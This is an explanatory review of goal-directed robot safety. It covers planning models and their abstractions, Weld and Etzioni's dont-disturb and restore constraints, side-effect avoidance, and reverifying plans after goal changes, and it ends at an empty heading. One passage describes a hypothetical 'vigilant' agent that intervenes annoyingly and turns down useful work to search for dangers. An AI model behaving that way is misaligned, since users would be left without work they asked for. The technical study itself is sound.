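# The safety of goal-directed robots and the soundness of their models of the world

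## What does a goal-directed robot rely on when it plans?

A goal-directed robot receives a goal and chooses its own actions to reach it. Most robots do not choose their actions. The arm that paints cars in a factory, for example, repeats movements that an engineer fixed in advance, in a space that the engineer cleared for it. For such a robot, as Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2016) observe in the textbook *Automated Planning and Acting*, the designer has already done the deliberating. In a home, the right actions depend on where things are, and nobody can specify in advance what a robot should do for every arrangement of a kitchen. People can only give the robot a goal, and it has to choose its actions by predicting their effects. It makes these predictions with its planning model, which is a description of states, actions and effects.

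In late 2026, few robots outside trials take open-ended instructions. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, count around 5 million industrial robots in use, built for single repetitive jobs, and call the more versatile AI robots "glitchy". Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, writes that the California company Figure reported in September that its humanoids, which run on a learned model, completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. Manufacturers built more than 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but only around 10% of them went into real-world applications (Wang, 2026, *Humanoid robot production surges*).

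### Cooking a pizza

*Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (2020), a survey from MIT by Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, contains an example small enough to follow completely. A kitchen holds a robot, a pizza and a book, and has four locations: the box, the plate, the table and the oven. A state is a full description of the situation in the model's terms, which here means the values of five variables: where the robot is, what it is holding, where the pizza is, where the book is, and whether the pizza is cooked. The robot can be in any of the four locations. The pizza and the book each have five possible values (the four locations, plus "none" while the robot is holding them), the gripper has three (pizza, book or nothing), and "cooked" has two. That gives 4 × 5 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 600 combinations. Many of these are impossible, such as the pizza being in the gripper and on the table at once, and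 removing them leaves 192.

Planning languages often store the same information as predicates, which are statements about objects that are true or false in a state, such as "the pizza is in the box" or "the gripper is empty". PDDL, the most widely used planning language, works this way.

An action has a precondition, which must be true before the robot can take it, and an effect, which the action makes true or false. In slightly simplified form, the kitchen has these:

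| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Move | The robot is at the starting place | The robot is at the new place |
| Pick up an object | The robot is where the object is, and its gripper is empty | The robot is holding the object |
| Put down an object | The robot is holding the object | The object is where the robot is, and the gripper is empty |
| Cook the pizza | The pizza is in the oven | The pizza is cooked |

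In the model, an action changes only what its effect mentions. This convention keeps the model short, since one line about picking things up covers every object in every place. It also matters a good deal for safety, because the model rules out every side effect its author did not write down.

A goal is a condition on states, in this case that the pizza is cooked and on the plate. Variables that the goal leaves out may take any value, so a final state with the book in the oven also satisfies the goal.

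A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one that satisfies the goal. Suppose the robot starts at the table with an empty gripper, the pizza is in its box, and the book is on the table. The robot can reach the goal in eight actions: move to the box, pick up the pizza, carry it to the oven, put it down, cook it, pick it up again, carry it to the plate, and put it down. To check the plan, the planner steps through it in the model. Each action's precondition must be true in the state produced by the previous action, and the last state must satisfy the goal.

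Suppose somebody moves the pizza to the table while the robot is on its way to the box. The precondition for picking it up at the box is now false, so the robot has to plan again from the new state, towards the same goal. Ghallab and colleagues treat this replanning as a normal part of acting. In a common scheme they describe, the robot plans some way towards the goal, carries out one or a few actions, looks at the result and plans again. In their account, making a complete plan in advance is feasible where the surroundings are predictable and well modelled, and necessary where actions are costly, risky or impossible to undo. A robot in a home can easily need a complete plan, because a scald is permanent, but be unable to make one, because people wander in and out.

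The eight-step plan is correct in the model. But the model has no variable for heat, so picking up the pizza from the oven is the same action as picking it up from the box, with the same precondition and effect. The model also has no variables for whether the oven is still on at the end or whether a person is standing beside it.

### Why no robot plans in full detail

The natural response is to add the missing variables, but each one multiplies the number of combinations. Adding one mug, which the robot can carry and set down like the book, increases the number of combinations in the kitchen from 600 to 4,000.

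Detail also lengthens plans. If a robot has $b$ actions to choose from at each step and a plan takes $d$ steps, there are $b^d$ possible sequences. At the start of the pizza task, the robot can go to any of three other places or pick up the book, so it has four choices. Four choices at each of eight steps make 65,536 sequences. If a more faithful model splits every action into ten small arm movements, each with ten possible directions, the plan has eighty steps and there are $10^{80}$ sequences. A good planner never lists them all, but planning still gets harder as the number grows. *Safe Goal-Directed Autonomy and the Need for Sound Abstractions*, a 2018 position paper by Srivastava, argues that this is true of every method of solution, whether search, dynamic programming or learning from trials. On this view, a household robot would gain nothing from a model that included the circuit diagram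 of every appliance.

Detailed models take computing time, are hard to build, and require information that the planner does not yet have. Ghallab and colleagues give the example of someone planning to take a book from a shelf, who considers whether the book is within reach and whether a hand is free, but not the gap beside the spine where the fingers will go. The textbook describes a planning model as "necessarily an imperfect approximation", a compromise between accuracy, speed and being understandable to its users.

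Robots plan with abstractions. An abstraction can leave out properties of the world or combine many small movements into one large action, and most planning models do both. For example, an abstract state might include "the robot is at the oven", which covers countless concrete states that differ in the exact position of the wheels and the angle of every joint. The abstraction function assigns each concrete state to its abstract state. For the robot's location, this function can be as simple as an area marked on a floor plan.

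Planning then happens on two levels. A high-level planner, or task planner, uses the abstract model to determine the order of the actions. A motion planner or a controller works out the physical movement for each one. Combining the two is called task and motion planning.

The configuration of an arm with seven joints consists of seven numbers, so it is a point in a seven-dimensional space $Q$. Let $F(q)=1$ when the arm touches nothing in configuration $q$. The motion planner looks for a continuous path $\tau$ that starts at the present configuration, ends at a suitable one, and satisfies $F(\tau(\lambda))=1$ at every point $\lambda$ along the way. Garrett and colleagues name two usual methods, random sampling of configurations and numerical optimisation of a whole trajectory. Both are useful in practice, but neither can prove that no path exists. If a planner finds no path, the task may be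 impossible or the planner may just have run out of time.

Extending motion planning to the whole kitchen does not work well. A robot can change its own joints at will, but it can move the pizza only by going over and grasping it, so at any moment it can't directly make most of the possible changes to the kitchen. The task planner helps by producing a plan skeleton, which is a sequence of actions with the grasp, the exact resting place and the path left blank for the robot to fill in.

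Sometimes a skeleton cannot be carried out at all. In another example from the survey, the goal is to put a pot on a particular burner, and the obvious skeleton is to go to the pot, pick it up, carry it over and put it down. If a kettle is standing on that burner, the robot cannot place the pot there safely, whatever path its arm takes. It needs a different skeleton that begins by moving the kettle. Because geometry can change the sequence of actions in this way, methods that treat the two levels independently cannot solve such problems in general, according to the survey.

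The motion planner, at the lower level, also relies on a model. The survey covers only problems where actions always have their predicted result, the state of the world is completely known, and every object consists of rigid parts of known shape, which excludes towels and people. The motion planner accounts for much of what the task planner leaves out, but a plan that passes at both levels has still been checked only against a description of the world.

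### Why trial and error cannot replace the model

Srivastava objects to robots that learn by trial and error instead of making predictions. Such robots are possible in principle, but people most want robots in places where errors are least tolerable. A bomb-disposal robot that learns on the job will soon be destroyed. A household assistant should not experiment to find out which medicine a person in insulin shock needs.

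Learning theory can sometimes show that a learned rule will, with high probability, rarely be wrong, but Srivastava considers this insufficient for safety in such settings. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended in 99% of its 10,000 daily movements still makes 100 mistakes a day. Safety then depends on which mistakes the robot makes, and that can't be determined from an average error rate.

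This argument applies only to dangerous errors. Ghallab and colleagues point out that making a minor mistake and trying again often takes less effort than extensive modelling. For example, a robot that misjudges its grip on a towel can try again.

A robot that practises in simulation still relies on a model, because the simulation is itself a planning model. Game-playing programs could learn from millions of attempts because a game simulator is a perfect model of the game. A robot that practised in a simulated kitchen where nothing is ever hot would learn nothing about burns.

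### From a safe plan to a safe robot

If a robot has to plan with a model, then any check on its plans before it acts is a check against a model too. The case for trusting such a plan runs as follows:

1. The plan is safe in the model.
2. The model is sound, meaning roughly that it allows for everything that can really happen.
3. So the plan is safe in the world.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt one of the premises. Suppose the pizza plan also has to meet a safety constraint, a condition that the robot must respect whatever its goal is. The constraint here is that the book must stay on the table. In the model, only picking up the book can take it off the table. The eight-step plan never does that, so it is quick to prove that the plan respects the constraint. But in the real kitchen, the robot's elbow knocks the book to the floor as the robot turns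 towards the box. Premise 1 was true and the check was correct, but premise 2 was false because the model could not represent a movement that knocks something over. If a pan of hot oil were on the table instead of the book, the same gap in the model could lead the robot to badly burn someone.

Most verification work addresses premise 1. It takes the model as given and checks whether any sequence of events within it breaks the constraint. This can be very hard, and the robot should not carry out a plan that fails the check. But a more powerful checker would not have saved the book, because it would have relied on the same model.

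The complaint that premise 2 is the neglected one comes from Srivastava's paper. It argues that researchers on planning and sequential decision-making made their advances by assuming that their models were perfect abstractions, which give exactly the true consequences of each action, and that those advances are therefore necessary but not sufficient for robots people can deploy. The main example is the blocks world, the field's best-known test problem. Its standard model implies that a gripper can always pick up a block with nothing on top of it, even when the neighbouring blocks leave no room. The paper cites robotics research in which planners that do well on the standard model produce unsafe solutions in simplified physical versions of the problem. This evidence is important to the argument because the planners had perfect sensing and perfect control of the arm, which leaves the model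 at fault. Srivastava proposes using models that may be "imprecise, but not incorrect". Where the abstraction has lost information, the model should explicitly mark the outcome as open.

The paper works through only one example, which concerns missing geometry. It asserts that other kinds of abstraction cause the same trouble, citing earlier results by Srivastava, Russell and Pinto. The problem it calls neglected was already known. Two years earlier, the standard textbook had described planning models as approximations and accepted the resulting errors where they are infrequent and without severe consequences. The disagreement is over what to do about severe errors, since replanning deals with a wrong prediction after the robot has acted on it. In March 2018 Srivastava co-chaired a symposium at Stanford on goal-directed autonomy. According to Amato, Bou Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *Reports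 on the 2018 AAAI Spring Symposium Series*, a main theme was using discrepancies between the expected and observed states of the world to correct a model or refine its abstraction. A robot can learn from a fallen book in this way, but with the pan of oil, its model has to allow for the elbow before the arm moves.

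## What does it mean for a robot to be safe whatever goal it is given?

The argument for trusting a plan starts from the premise that the plan is safe in the model. "Safe" here has to mean something other than reaching the goal. In the pizza kitchen, a robot that gives up because somebody is standing at the oven has failed safely, while one that delivers the pizza but leaves the oven on has reached its goal and may burn the house down.

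In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) measured success and safety separately. In one of their examples, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is near the table. It can do this by laying the knife on the table or shutting it in a drawer. A counter hidden from the planner goes up whenever the plan includes an action that is dangerous in the circumstances. A plan is safe if it reaches the goal with the counter still at zero.

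The researchers gave 1,044 such tasks to 23 language models in November 2025. The best planner failed to produce a workable plan for only 0.4% of tasks, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. We can infer little about a model's safety from its skill at reaching goals. Among the 18 open-source models, the share of workable plans ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while the share of plans, workable or not, that avoided danger stayed between 38% and 57%.

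These models had to infer which actions were dangerous. The alternative is to state the safety constraints explicitly and have the planner respect them.

### Two constraints and a ranking

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, worked out how a planner could be safe whatever goal it is given. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of their scenarios, a robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that nobody had backed up.

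They define two kinds of constraint. The stronger is *dont-disturb*, which forbids the agent to make a condition false at any point if it was true at the start. Let $W_0$ be the initial state and $W_j$ the state after the $j$-th action. A condition $C$ may contain variables, as in "file $f$ is private", and a substitution $\theta$ replaces them with particular objects. A plan of $n$ actions satisfies dont-disturb($C$) if, for every $j$ from 1 to $n$ and every $\theta$,

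$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta,$$

where $\models$ means that the condition is true in that state. If one of a user's files is already public, the agent doesn't have to make it private. It only has to avoid exposing any others.

The weaker constraint, *restore*, concerns only the final state. It suits things like drawers, which a robot may open as long as it closes them afterwards. A plan satisfies restore($C$) with respect to a goal $G$ if, for every $\theta$,

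$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta \text{ then } W_n \models C\theta \text{ or } G \models \neg C\theta.$$

The last part makes an exception for goals that require the condition to be false. Both constraints use the state in which the agent receives its command as their reference point, which causes complications when the goal changes.

Dont-disturb takes priority over the goal, so if the agent can free disk space only by deleting valuable files, it must refuse. The goal takes priority over restore, so if the agent can carry out a command only by leaving a drawer open, it should leave the drawer open.

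Dont-disturb constraints can never contradict each other, however many there are, because an agent can satisfy them all by doing nothing. If it does nothing, every condition that was true at the start stays true. If one constraint protects "the door is open" and another protects "the door is not open", the agent may not open or close the door. Constraints that require a condition to be true over some period are different, because two of them can conflict. Weld and Etzioni note that no algorithm can decide in general whether a set of such constraints is consistent. Their dont-disturb constraints avoid this problem, although they may still leave no way to reach a particular goal.

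### The test for each new action

The planner works backwards from the goal. It adds an action because the action makes something true that the goal, or another action, needs. Before adding one, it compares each of the action's effects with each dont-disturb constraint and works out the condition $R$ under which the effect would break the constraint. For example, if the constraint protects "$P$ or $Q$" and the action makes $P$ false, then $R$ is "$Q$ is false". If the effect can't break any constraint, the planner adds the action. Otherwise it has four possible responses:

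| Response | When it is available | What the planner does | Time it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Adds the action | Linear in the size of the initial state |
| Confront | The effect occurs only if some condition $S$ is true | Adds the action, and plans to make $S$ false beforehand | Linear in the size of $S$ |
| Evade | The planner can ensure that $R$ is false afterwards | Adds the action, and plans the steps that ensure this | The time needed to work out what must be true before the action |
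| Refuse | Always | Rejects the action and looks for another | Constant |

For the disk-cleaning agent, the constraint is dont-disturb("$f$ is on tape or $f$ is still a file"). Deleting paper.tex, which is not backed up on tape, would break this constraint. The planner can't disavow the effect, because the file exists at the start. It can't confront the effect either, because deletion removes the file under all conditions. It has to evade the harm by copying the file to tape first, or refuse the deletion and find another way to free space.

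The disavow rule, as Weld and Etzioni state it, has a gap. Suppose the goal is to free disk space and finish with a blank tape. The agent copies paper.tex to tape, deletes it from the disk and then wipes the tape. Wiping makes "paper.tex is on tape" false, but that was already false at the start, so the rule allows the wipe. The file is gone from both places, which the definition of dont-disturb forbids. To close the gap, the planner should disavow an effect only if the whole protected condition was already false for that file at the start.

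Comparing an action with a constraint is fast, taking time proportional to $e \times c$, where $e$ is the number of facts in the action's effects and $c$ is the number of terms in the constraint when it is written in a standard logical form. It is harder to predict how these checks change the search as a whole. Rejecting actions leaves fewer plans to explore, but the planner may have to look much deeper to find a safe one, and it may never stop.

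When a robot rejects one action, its planner looks for another, so the robot has grounds to refuse the goal itself only once the planner has run out of alternatives. If the planner never stops searching, the robot can't reach that point, so a working robot also needs a time limit after which it gives up.

The planner handles restore constraints after it has found a safe plan for the goal, by adding cleaning-up goals for whatever the plan has disturbed. It tests the cleaning actions too, since wiping a counter can drop crumbs on a clean floor. If it cannot achieve one of the cleaning-up goals, it abandons that one and goes on to the next. The planner may choose a messy way to reach the goal when an equally good clean one exists. Weld and Etzioni did not meet this problem in the cases they investigated because, they explain, most actions in kitchens and computer systems are easy to reverse.

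### Other ways to specify harm

A utility function assigns a value to every state, and the robot looks for the plan with the best result. Utility functions can express degrees of harm and trade-offs, such as how many broken eggs an omelette justifies, whereas a dont-disturb constraint treats every violation as equally forbidden. Weld and Etzioni object that utility functions require more searching. Their planner can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and meets the constraints, but a planner that must find the best plan may have to examine all of them.

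Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) proved in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* that deciding whether a plan ends in the best reachable state is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard as deciding whether a planning problem has a solution. By contrast, checking a finished plan against a dont-disturb constraint takes one pass through its states. A utility function can also justify serious harm. Lindner and colleagues apply one to the footbridge problem, in which pushing a man off a bridge would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. If each life counts for one unit of utility, the only permissible plan is to push him.

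Temporal logic can describe whole behaviours, including the order and timing of events. A designer could use it to require that the robot turn off the oven within five minutes of taking out the pizza, which neither dont-disturb nor restore can express. The robot would have to prove that its actions meet the requirement before carrying them out. Weld and Etzioni call this approach elegant but computationally intractable, and found the available planners too slow.

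Their objection has since lost some of its force. PDDL3, an extension of the standard planning language, includes temporal constraints, and *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) uses it to require that a robot never place a block on a fragile one. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) focuses on the simpler case of a condition that must be false throughout the plan. Its planner learns during the search which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition, and it often did better than earlier methods in a large experiment. Such a condition is stricter than dont-disturb, though. If the condition is "there is oil on the floor" and somebody has already spilled some, the robot has no acceptable plan, even for mopping it up.

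The remaining option is to do without planning and have engineers design safe reactions to each situation. The robot then doesn't need to reason about harm. But the engineers have to design new reactions for every goal and for every user with a different idea of harm, which defeats the purpose of a general household robot. *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023) describes a compromise in which designers write rules about which states are acceptable, and the planner works out which actions those rules forbid or require. A few such rules can replace many hand-written reactions.

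### Harm by omission

An agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint. So a robot that stands by while a toddler pulls a pan of hot oil off the stove is safe by this definition, although it violates the second half of Asimov's law.

Weld and Etzioni call an agent *vigilant* if it prevents people from harming themselves. They suggest labelling each constraint to show whose actions it covers: the agent's own, a particular person's or everyone's. But they argue that vigilance would work badly, because the agent doesn't know what other people are trying to do and might tidy away things they are still using. They expect users to find its interventions extremely annoying. It might also turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers.

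Lindner and colleagues show that a strict duty to prevent harm can be impossible to fulfil. Under what they call the Asimovian principle, a plan is impermissible if it ends with a harm that some other plan would have prevented. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever saves five people and kills one. The robot could prevent the five deaths by pulling the lever, and the single death by leaving it alone, so neither choice is permissible.

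A duty to prevent only the dangers that somebody thought of in advance is easier to handle. The state rules in the 2023 constraint-programming system can force the robot to act when this is necessary to keep or restore safety. For example, a rule that the stove must be off when no adult is in the kitchen would require the robot to turn it off, no matter who had left it on.

### Harms that nobody listed

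Dont-disturb has the same limitation. Leike, Martic and colleagues object in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) that writing out every constraint, as Weld and Etzioni do, is laborious, brittle and unlikely to scale. Much of the later work is therefore on avoiding *side effects*, meaning changes that are not part of the goal, without anyone having to list them.

In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) tested several versions of this idea. In their main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it crosses. A beaver and a raccoon cannot cross oily squares, and the truck can clean only three of them. An ordinary planner produced a plan with 17 side effects that blocked all three of the animals' possible goals. Minimising the number of side effects reduced them to 13 but still blocked all three goals. A planner that minimised the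 number of blocked goals blocked only one, but it took 38 seconds instead of half a second, and somebody had to supply the list of the animals' possible goals.

For systems that learn from rewards, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues propose in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) an extra reward for staying able to do other tasks later, so the designer doesn't have to define side effects. Klassen and colleagues reply that preserving the robot's own abilities is not enough. For example, a tall robot can still reach something it has put on a high shelf, but shorter people cannot.

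Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, returned to counting changes and tested it on a larger scale. They measured disruption as the number of facts that differ between the first state and the last. They gave a planner 1,847 standard problems, with half an hour for each. It found an optimal plan for 948 of them when it ignored disruption, but solved at most 138 when it also had to account for disruption exactly. An approximate method, which can count the same change twice, solved between 863 and 893. The exact method reduced disruption in 10% to 37% of the problems that both it and the ordinary planner solved, depending on the weight given to disruption. In most of the others, the ordinary planner's plan already changed as little as possible.

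A count of changes is still a poor measure of harm. Moving a mug counts as much as breaking it, and the count leaves out any danger that arises and passes before the plan ends. Pozanco and colleagues would like users to be able to weight each fact by how much it matters, but that would bring back part of the work of listing harms.

None of these methods can count a change that the model cannot represent. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) includes this among six ways a goal can leave out something its author cares about. In the pizza kitchen, the model has no variable for whether the oven is on, so leaving it on does not count as a side effect. Some robots run by language models add new safety rules during use, as *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes.

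### The assumption of a correct model

Weld and Etzioni explicitly assume that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that only the agent changes the world, and that every action has a single predictable result. They also assume that the description of each action lists every fact the action changes.

The definition of dont-disturb works only if nothing besides the robot changes the world. If the constraint protects "the book is on the table" and a person picks up the book while the robot is at the oven, the condition becomes false. By this definition, the robot has broken the constraint without touching the book. A definition for a shared kitchen has to distinguish changes the robot causes from changes others cause.

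The do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues permits a plan only if every harm in the final state would still be there had the robot left out any of its actions, or any combination of them. The person would have taken the book anyway, so the robot is not to blame. The principle also rules out some plans that dont-disturb permits. Suppose the stove is on at the start and the robot turns it off and then on again. Dont-disturb permits this because the stove was already on, but do-no-harm does not, because leaving out the last action would have left the stove off. But the number of combinations doubles with each action in the plan, and Lindner and colleagues prove that the check is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

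The requirement to list every effect is harder to remove. The planner checks only the effects listed in an action's description, so a dont-disturb constraint on the book would not have stopped the move in which the robot's elbow knocked it to the floor. Newer systems have the same limitation. *SafeInferCom* (2026), which checks a robot's plan while a language model is still writing it, guarantees the plan's validity only relative to the specification it receives. The guarantee expressly excludes omissions in the model of the world and failures of perception or physical execution.

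## What must be checked again when the goal or the plan changes?

The dont-disturb and restore constraints are defined for a robot that receives one command, makes one plan and carries it out. In a home, something usually interrupts the plan. For example, somebody might move the pizza while the robot is on its way to fetch it, or the doorbell might ring while a pan is on the stove.

In a *plan revision*, the robot changes its actions but keeps its goal. This is all it needs to do when the pizza it has to deliver moves. In a *goal change*, the robot replaces the goal itself, as when its owner tells it to leave the cooking and answer the door. In both cases, it ends up with a plan that nobody has checked, in a state that its earlier plan helped to create.

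### Robots that set their own goals

A goal change can also come from the robot itself. In 2010, Molineaux, Klenk and Aha described *goal-driven autonomy*, in which an agent that meets something unexpected may decide to pursue a different goal. The agent repeats four steps:

1. Detect a discrepancy between what it observes and what its plan led it to expect.
2. Explain the discrepancy by finding a likely cause.
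3. Form a new goal that suits the explanation.
4. Manage the goals, by deciding which to pursue now and which to postpone or drop.

Suppose a robot carrying laundry through the kitchen expects the burner to be off and finds it lit. If someone has probably forgotten it, the robot should form the goal of turning it off. If the cook has only turned away to fetch the salt, the robot should carry on with the laundry. The robot finds the same discrepancy in both cases, so explaining it wrongly can lead to a harmful goal.

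Goal-driven autonomy is most useful where people cannot give instructions. *GRAVITAS* (Bride, Dong and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for an underwater vehicle that surveys the seabed for long periods with little communication, and may meet strong currents or hostile vessels. The system plans with a model checker, a program that searches the states a model can reach. If the program finds a state in which the survey is complete, it outputs the actions that lead there as the plan. When a new goal arises, the system can check whether it conflicts with the existing goals and select a compatible subset. Bride and colleagues demonstrated the method in a simulated survey mission.

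The danger in the kitchen comes from the half-finished cooking. A test for conflicting goals would not reveal it, because heating soup and answering the door are compatible goals that the robot can pursue one after the other.

Researchers cannot yet say precisely which situations call for a new goal and which call for repairing the plan or replanning, according to *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems* by Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues. The paper cites Paredes and Ruml, who argued in 2017 that goal-driven autonomy amounts to planning at several levels of abstraction. On that view, a household robot could have one lasting goal, such as helping its owner, and answering the door would be a revised plan for achieving it. The burner is lit under either description, but the choice of description affects the robot's obligations, because dont-disturb and restore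 both refer back to the moment when the robot received its command.

### A pan on a lit burner

A robot stands at the stove with a pan of soup on an unlit burner, and its owner is upstairs. The safety constraint is that a lit burner must never be unattended. The robot's plan for heating the soup is to light the burner, wait until the soup is hot and turn the burner off. Its plan for answering the door is to go to the hall and open the door. A checker has approved both plans. The robot has just lit the burner when the owner tells it to answer the door at once.

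| What the robot does | State at the start | Is a lit burner ever unattended? |
|---|---|---|
| Light the burner, heat the soup, turn the burner off | Burner off | No |
| Go to the hall, open the door | Burner off | No |
| Light the burner, go to the hall, open the door | Burner off | Yes |

A plan $\pi$ is safe from state $s$, written $\text{Safe}(\pi, s)$, if every state it passes through when started from $s$ meets the constraint. Let $A$ be the cooking plan and $B$ the plan for the door. In $s_0$ the burner is off, and in $s_1$ the robot has just lit it. The checker has established $\text{Safe}(A, s_0)$ and $\text{Safe}(B, s_0)$. When the robot abandons the cooking, it carries out $B$ from $s_1$, but neither result implies $\text{Safe}(B, s_1)$.

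Revising the plan can cause the same accident even when the goal stays the same. If the robot notices that the soup needs salt and adds a trip to the pantry, it leaves the burner unattended. Any altered plan therefore needs *reverification*, a new check against the safety constraints that starts from the state the robot is actually in.

### How a new command cancels an old obligation

Reverification catches the danger only if the constraints still apply to the burner. A dont-disturb constraint on "the burner is off" would rule out cooking, so a designer might use restore instead, which lets the robot light the burner as long as the burner is off at the end. The burner was off when the robot received its first command, so the cooking plan had to end with it off.

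The second command arrives in state $W_1$, just after the robot has lit the burner. Restore takes this as its new reference state. If $C$ is "the burner is off", $G'$ is the goal of answering the door and $W_n$ is the state at the end of the new plan, the constraint becomes

$$\text{if } W_1 \models C \text{ then } W_n \models C \text{ or } G' \models \neg C.$$

The burner is lit in $W_1$, so $C$ is false there and the constraint requires nothing. The robot can leave the burner on all night and still satisfy restore, because the lit burner now counts as part of the robot's starting situation.

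Dont-disturb doesn't have this problem. Suppose the robot has respected dont-disturb($C$) since its first command in $W_0$, and a new command arrives in $W_k$. Every instance of $C$ that was true in $W_0$ must still be true in $W_k$, because the robot was never allowed to make it false. Resetting the reference state to $W_k$ therefore keeps all of those instances protected and adds any that have become true since.

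A designer could use this fact by applying dont-disturb to the condition "the burner is off or somebody is attending it". It is true when the second command arrives, because the robot is standing at the stove. Walking to the hall would make it false, so the planner would have to turn the burner off first. But this works only if the designer foresaw the danger and the planning model has a predicate for attending a burner.

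The other option is to carry the old obligation forward. For this, the robot has to remember the state in which it received its first command, or at least list what has changed since. For the conditions $C$ that restore protects, the list when the new command arrives is

$$D_k = \{\,C\theta : W_0 \models C\theta \text{ and } W_k \not\models C\theta\,\}.$$

The new plan must make everything on this list true again by the end, except where the new goal requires otherwise. It must also restore anything true in $W_k$ that it disturbs. The lit burner is on the list, so the robot has to turn it off.

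The list needs some corrections before a robot can use it. It includes changes that other people made, so if the owner has lit a second burner, the robot would turn that one off too. The robot therefore has to record who or what caused each change. It also has to treat finished goals differently from abandoned ones. If the owner asks for the lamp to be turned on, and asks for a book once it is on, the robot should leave the lamp on while it gets the book. If the owner cancels the lamp request just as the lamp comes on, the robot should probably turn it off again.

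Timing is a more serious problem. Restore applies only to the final state, so the robot could talk to the visitor for an hour and then turn the burner off. Weld and Etzioni also rank the goal above restore, so the robot may leave the burner on if turning it off would keep the robot from reaching the door. Carrying the obligation forward is enough for an open drawer, but for a burner the robot needs a deadline or a constraint that applies throughout the plan.

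### Which alterations need a new check?

Rechecking a whole plan after every small change can be slow. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, Gordon (2000) worked out which changes cannot break a property the plan already has, and how to recheck the plan quickly after other changes. These properties are specific versions of Asimov's law, such as "never delete a user's file".

In Gordon's system, a plan is a finite-state automaton. Each state represents a subtask, and each transition between states has a condition specifying which actions lead from one to the next. Such a plan can run for ever, which suits a robot that keeps responding to its surroundings. In her main example, a rover on another planet collects samples and passes them to a second rover, which takes them to a lander. The lander also transmits data to Earth. Before the plan is used, a model checker verifies it, and people or programs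 repair it if it fails. The agents later alter the plan to deal with unexpected events, for example by dropping the "transmit" action if the lander's transmitter breaks. An agent then reverifies the altered plan. If the plan fails, the agents must choose a different alteration or repair it. They repeat this cycle for as long as they operate.

Gordon considers invariance and response properties. An *invariance* property forbids something at all times, such as the second rover delivering while the lander is transmitting. A *response* property requires one action to be followed eventually by another. For example, if the first rover delivers, the lander must eventually receive. A cooking robot might have to satisfy the response property that whenever it lights the burner, it eventually turns the burner off.

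| Alteration | Does it preserve invariance? | Does it preserve response? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a transition or narrow its condition | Yes | Yes |
| Make an action lead along another existing transition, or back to the same state | Yes, if there is only one plan | Not necessarily |
| Make an action lead along a new transition to a different state | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Add a transition or broaden its condition | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

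Removing a transition from a plan preserves the plan's properties. Let $L(S)$ be the set of action sequences that plan $S$ allows. The plan has a property if every sequence in $L(S)$ has it. Removing a transition produces a plan $S'$ with $L(S') \subseteq L(S)$, so every remaining sequence still has the property. The same is true of removing a transition while the robot is carrying out the plan, because whatever the robot has already done, followed by anything the smaller plan allows, was possible under the old plan.

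The sequences in Gordon's proof are endless, and she assumes that an altered plan still specifies what to do in every situation. Suppose an alteration breaks this assumption by removing the only transition out of the state "burner lit", which is to turn the burner off. No endless sequence passes through that state any more, so the response property is formally true, even though a real robot could light the burner and get stuck in that state.

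The second row covers a robot that waits in its present state when it cannot continue. Waiting adds no forbidden action, so the invariance properties still hold. But a robot that waits forever may never turn off the burner, which violates the response property. If several agents each have their own plan, the invariance result also fails, because one agent's waiting can produce combinations of actions that the joint plan ruled out.

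Abandoning the soup to answer the door adds a transition from "burner lit" to "go to the hall", so this change belongs in the last row and the robot has to reverify. Gordon's general method for reverifying starts at the altered transition and checks only what can happen from there on. She tested it on randomly generated plans for three agents with 45 states each, averaging over 30 runs. After an arbitrary change to one transition, the method reduced the time to check response properties from 0.77 to 0.09 seconds, and invariance properties from 0.4 to less than 0.002 seconds.

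When an alteration only broadens the condition on an existing transition of a single plan, a much faster test can check that transition alone. For response properties, this test took about six microseconds, compared with 48 minutes for full reverification, roughly half a billion times faster. Part of the difference is that full reverification searched for every violation, finding more than 12,000 on average, while the faster test only accepts or rejects the alteration.

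The quick test never accepts an alteration that breaks the property, but it rejects many that are harmless. Half of its answers were false alarms in the 45-state plans, and a third were in the 25-state plans. For example, if a transition allows only "turn the burner off", the test rejects adding "wipe the counter", even if the robot always turns the burner off a moment later. Gordon argues that the test's speed makes up for the false alarms, since an agent can try many alterations in the time one full check takes.

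She leaves repairing failed plans to future work. Her methods also do not cover time limits, so they can require that the robot eventually turn off a burner, but not that it do so by a deadline. The properties she checks concern the robot's actions, not their results, so a plan in which the robot turns the knob passes even if the knob is broken.

### Verifying the rules for revision

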